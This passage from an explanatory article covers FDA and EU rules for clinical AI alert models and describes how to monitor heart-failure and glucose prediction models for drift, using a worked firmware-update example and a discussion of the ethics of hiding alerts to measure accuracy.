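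The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance gives a hypothetical example from intensive care. An AI system sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The maker can release a version that meets these terms without a new submission. If a retrained version turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to advertise that, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions.

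Other examples in the document also apply to sensors. A skin-lesion app can add new smartphones that meet the camera specification in its plan, but not a thermal camera. Similarly, a heart-failure plan could allow new watches whose heart-rate error is below a stated limit. The skin app also needs a new submission before it can give its results to patients instead of clinicians. The DOT-HF trial, in which alarms from implants increased admissions, is a good reason for that rule.

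A sensitivity margin is much easier to meet in diabetes than in heart failure. Suppose a model catches 80% of events and its plan requires proof that a retrained version catches at least 75%. If the new version also catches 80%, the company needs about 500 events for an 80% chance of proving it meets the margin. A hundred people on insulin have that many lows in a week, though the company would want more people, because one person's lows resemble each other. At the event rate in the MultiSENSE test group, 500 heart-failure events would take about 3,200 patient-years, so a company with a heart-failure model may rarely be able to use its plan.

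### The European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers these models. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that monitors vital signs goes in class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. A notified body (an independent organisation designated by a government) has to assess any product in class IIa or higher before it is sold.

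The manufacturer must also collect data on the product in use and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or public health is at risk. It has to report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents too, which is a reason to keep good counts of false alerts and complaints.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that a notified body has to assess. The duties cover data quality, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The Act says the people overseeing a system must be able to recognise automation bias, the topic that the FDA cut from its decision-support guidance. It also requires manufacturers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning in use. A change doesn't need a new assessment if the manufacturer described it in the original one, much as with an American change control plan.

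The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed exempting medical devices from direct application of most of the high-risk duties. Summaries from different months therefore give different dates, and a company should use the date in the version of the Act in force when it plans its launch.

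### What to track, and when to step in

The rules leave the details of monitoring mostly to the manufacturer. A workable procedure for a heart-failure model has six steps:

1. **Record what is normal.** Before launch, run the model silently for a month or two. Note the usual daily values of everything in step 2, separately for each device model and software version.
2. **Check the inputs and alerts every day.** Track the average and spread of each input, the hours of wear per patient, the share of patients sending no data, and the number of alerts. Break these down by device, software version and patient group.
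3. **Set limits that trigger a review.** A common choice is three standard deviations either side of the usual value. If daily values follow a bell curve, each chart crosses its limits by chance about once a year, so a team with 20 charts gets a false trigger every two or three weeks.
4. **Compare predictions with outcomes when the records arrive.** With a one-week horizon and hospital records that take a month, the results are at least five weeks old. Suppose 1,000 patients have an expected 40 decompensations in four weeks. Chance alone could produce anything from about 28 to 52, so only a change of roughly 30% or more would stand out.
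5. **Choose the repair that fits the fault.** If the sensor or its software has changed, fix the input. If the model still ranks patients well but its risks are too high or low, recalibrate it. If the ranking has worsened, retrain it and repeat the tests on new patients.
6. **Withdraw the alerts if the cause is unknown and patients could come to harm.** The clinic needs a substitute ready, such as weekly phone calls, because staff may have stopped checking on patients without alerts.

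In guidance from 2024, the FDA asks makers similar questions, including how they will identify worse performance in subgroups of patients and whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version.

Makers of glucose models can check predictions within the hour, but the readings they check against come from the same sensor that supplied the inputs. They therefore also need a supply of finger-prick readings to catch faults like the one in the FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors.

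### A firmware update that doubles the alerts

Suppose 1,000 heart-failure patients wear the same watch. Each morning the model compares the night's resting heart rate with a fixed personal baseline and flags about 2% of patients, or 20 a day. In past months the daily count had a standard deviation of 5, so the review limits are 5 and 35, three standard deviations either side of 20. One Monday the watch's maker starts releasing new firmware. The count is 30 on Thursday, when half the patients have the update, and 40 the following Monday, when they all do.

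The chart of total alerts triggers a review only on the second Monday. A chart split by firmware version would show the problem on Thursday, with 20 alerts among the 500 patients on the updated firmware and 10 among the rest.

The team then checks the inputs. Average night-time heart rate has risen by 0.6 beats per minute since the previous week in patients with the new firmware, but hasn't changed in the others. With 500 patients, chance would shift the average by only about 0.05. A heatwave or flu outbreak would have affected both groups, so the firmware is the likely cause.

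An upward shift of 0.6 beats per minute in measured heart rate can double the number of alerts, even though consumer standards tolerate errors of 5. If a patient's nightly heart rate has a standard deviation of 2 beats per minute, the shift adds 0.3 to every z-score. Suppose an alert fires when the z-score is above 2.05, which happens on 2% of nights if the scores follow a bell curve. After the shift, it fires on every night that would have scored above 1.75, which is 4% of nights.

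Retraining would be the wrong repair because the model hasn't changed. The team could restart everyone's baseline, but the model would give no alerts for a week or more, and nurses would have to phone the patients at highest risk. The team could instead subtract 0.6 from the new readings, but that changes how a regulated device works, so in the US the company should first check whether its change control plan allows it. Either way, the team should tell the clinics which days were affected and mark those days in the data so that the next version of the model isn't trained on them.

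If the firmware had lowered the readings by 0.6 beats, the count would have dropped to about 9 alerts a day, which is still inside the daily limits. The model would be missing more decompensations, but nurses would not complain about getting fewer alerts. The weekly total would show the drop, with about 65 alerts instead of 140, so the team needs weekly charts with a lower limit as well as daily ones.

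### Measuring accuracy when staff act on alerts

Alerts have to be compared with patient outcomes to check whether they are right, because daily charts can't show this. The comparison stops being reliable once treatment starts to prevent the events that the model predicted. Suppose a clinic collects 2,500 patient-weeks of data, and 50 of those weeks would end in admission if nobody acted. The model flags 200 weeks, including 40 of the 50. Staff give extra treatment in 100 of the flagged weeks and prevent 20 admissions.

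| How the clinic measures accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| True values, if nobody had acted | 80% | 20% |
| Admissions only, with staff acting on alerts | 67% | 10% |
| Admissions or extra treatment, with staff acting | 92% | 55% |
| Alerts hidden for a random tenth of patients | 80% on average | 20% on average |

Counting only admissions makes the model look worse than it is, but counting treatments makes it look better than it is, because the alerts caused the treatments. A model that flagged patients at random would also look accurate if staff treated everyone it flagged. It is more accurate to count a treatment only when a clinician who didn't know about the alert finds signs of congestion, but few clinics can spare a second clinician for this.

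A silent period before launch gives the true values without this distortion, and it also supplies the normal ranges for the daily charts. After a year of new drugs and new watches, however, the results no longer describe the current clinic. Running an updated model silently beside the old one only partly solves this, because staff are still acting on the old model's alerts. When one of those alerts prompts a treatment that prevents deterioration, the new model's alert for the same patient will look like a false alarm.

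Hiding the alerts for a random group of patients keeps the measurement current, but collecting enough admissions is slow. If the group were a tenth of the patients in this example, it would have only 5 admissions. If the model flagged 4 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 38% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to about 11 points either side takes 50 admissions in the group without alerts, and acting on the alerts would have prevented 20 of those.

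### Whether hiding alerts is ethical

Those 20 admissions are the main objection to hidden alerts. The software has identified someone in danger, and nobody tells the patient or the doctor. Patients wear a sensor expecting somebody to act on what it finds, and a person could die while the warning is withheld.

The reply is that the cost is real only if acting on the alerts helps, and for most heart-failure alerts nobody has shown that it does. In ALLEVIATE-HF, the patients whose alerts went to nurses had more deaths and heart-failure events than those whose alerts stayed hidden. Doing without a hidden group also has a cost, because a model retrained on distorted outcomes can give everyone worse warnings. Patients in the hidden group still get their usual care, and the clinic can ask for their consent, rotate the group every few months and always show the very highest scores. (The hidden group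 then provides no information about patients with those scores.)

This reply is convincing for a wearable with no successful randomised trial. It is much weaker for pressure sensors in the pulmonary artery, which have reduced heart-failure admissions in randomised trials, and for insulin pumps that pause delivery. For these devices, a team should rely on the silent period, independent measurements and close monitoring of the inputs, and accept a less certain estimate of accuracy.
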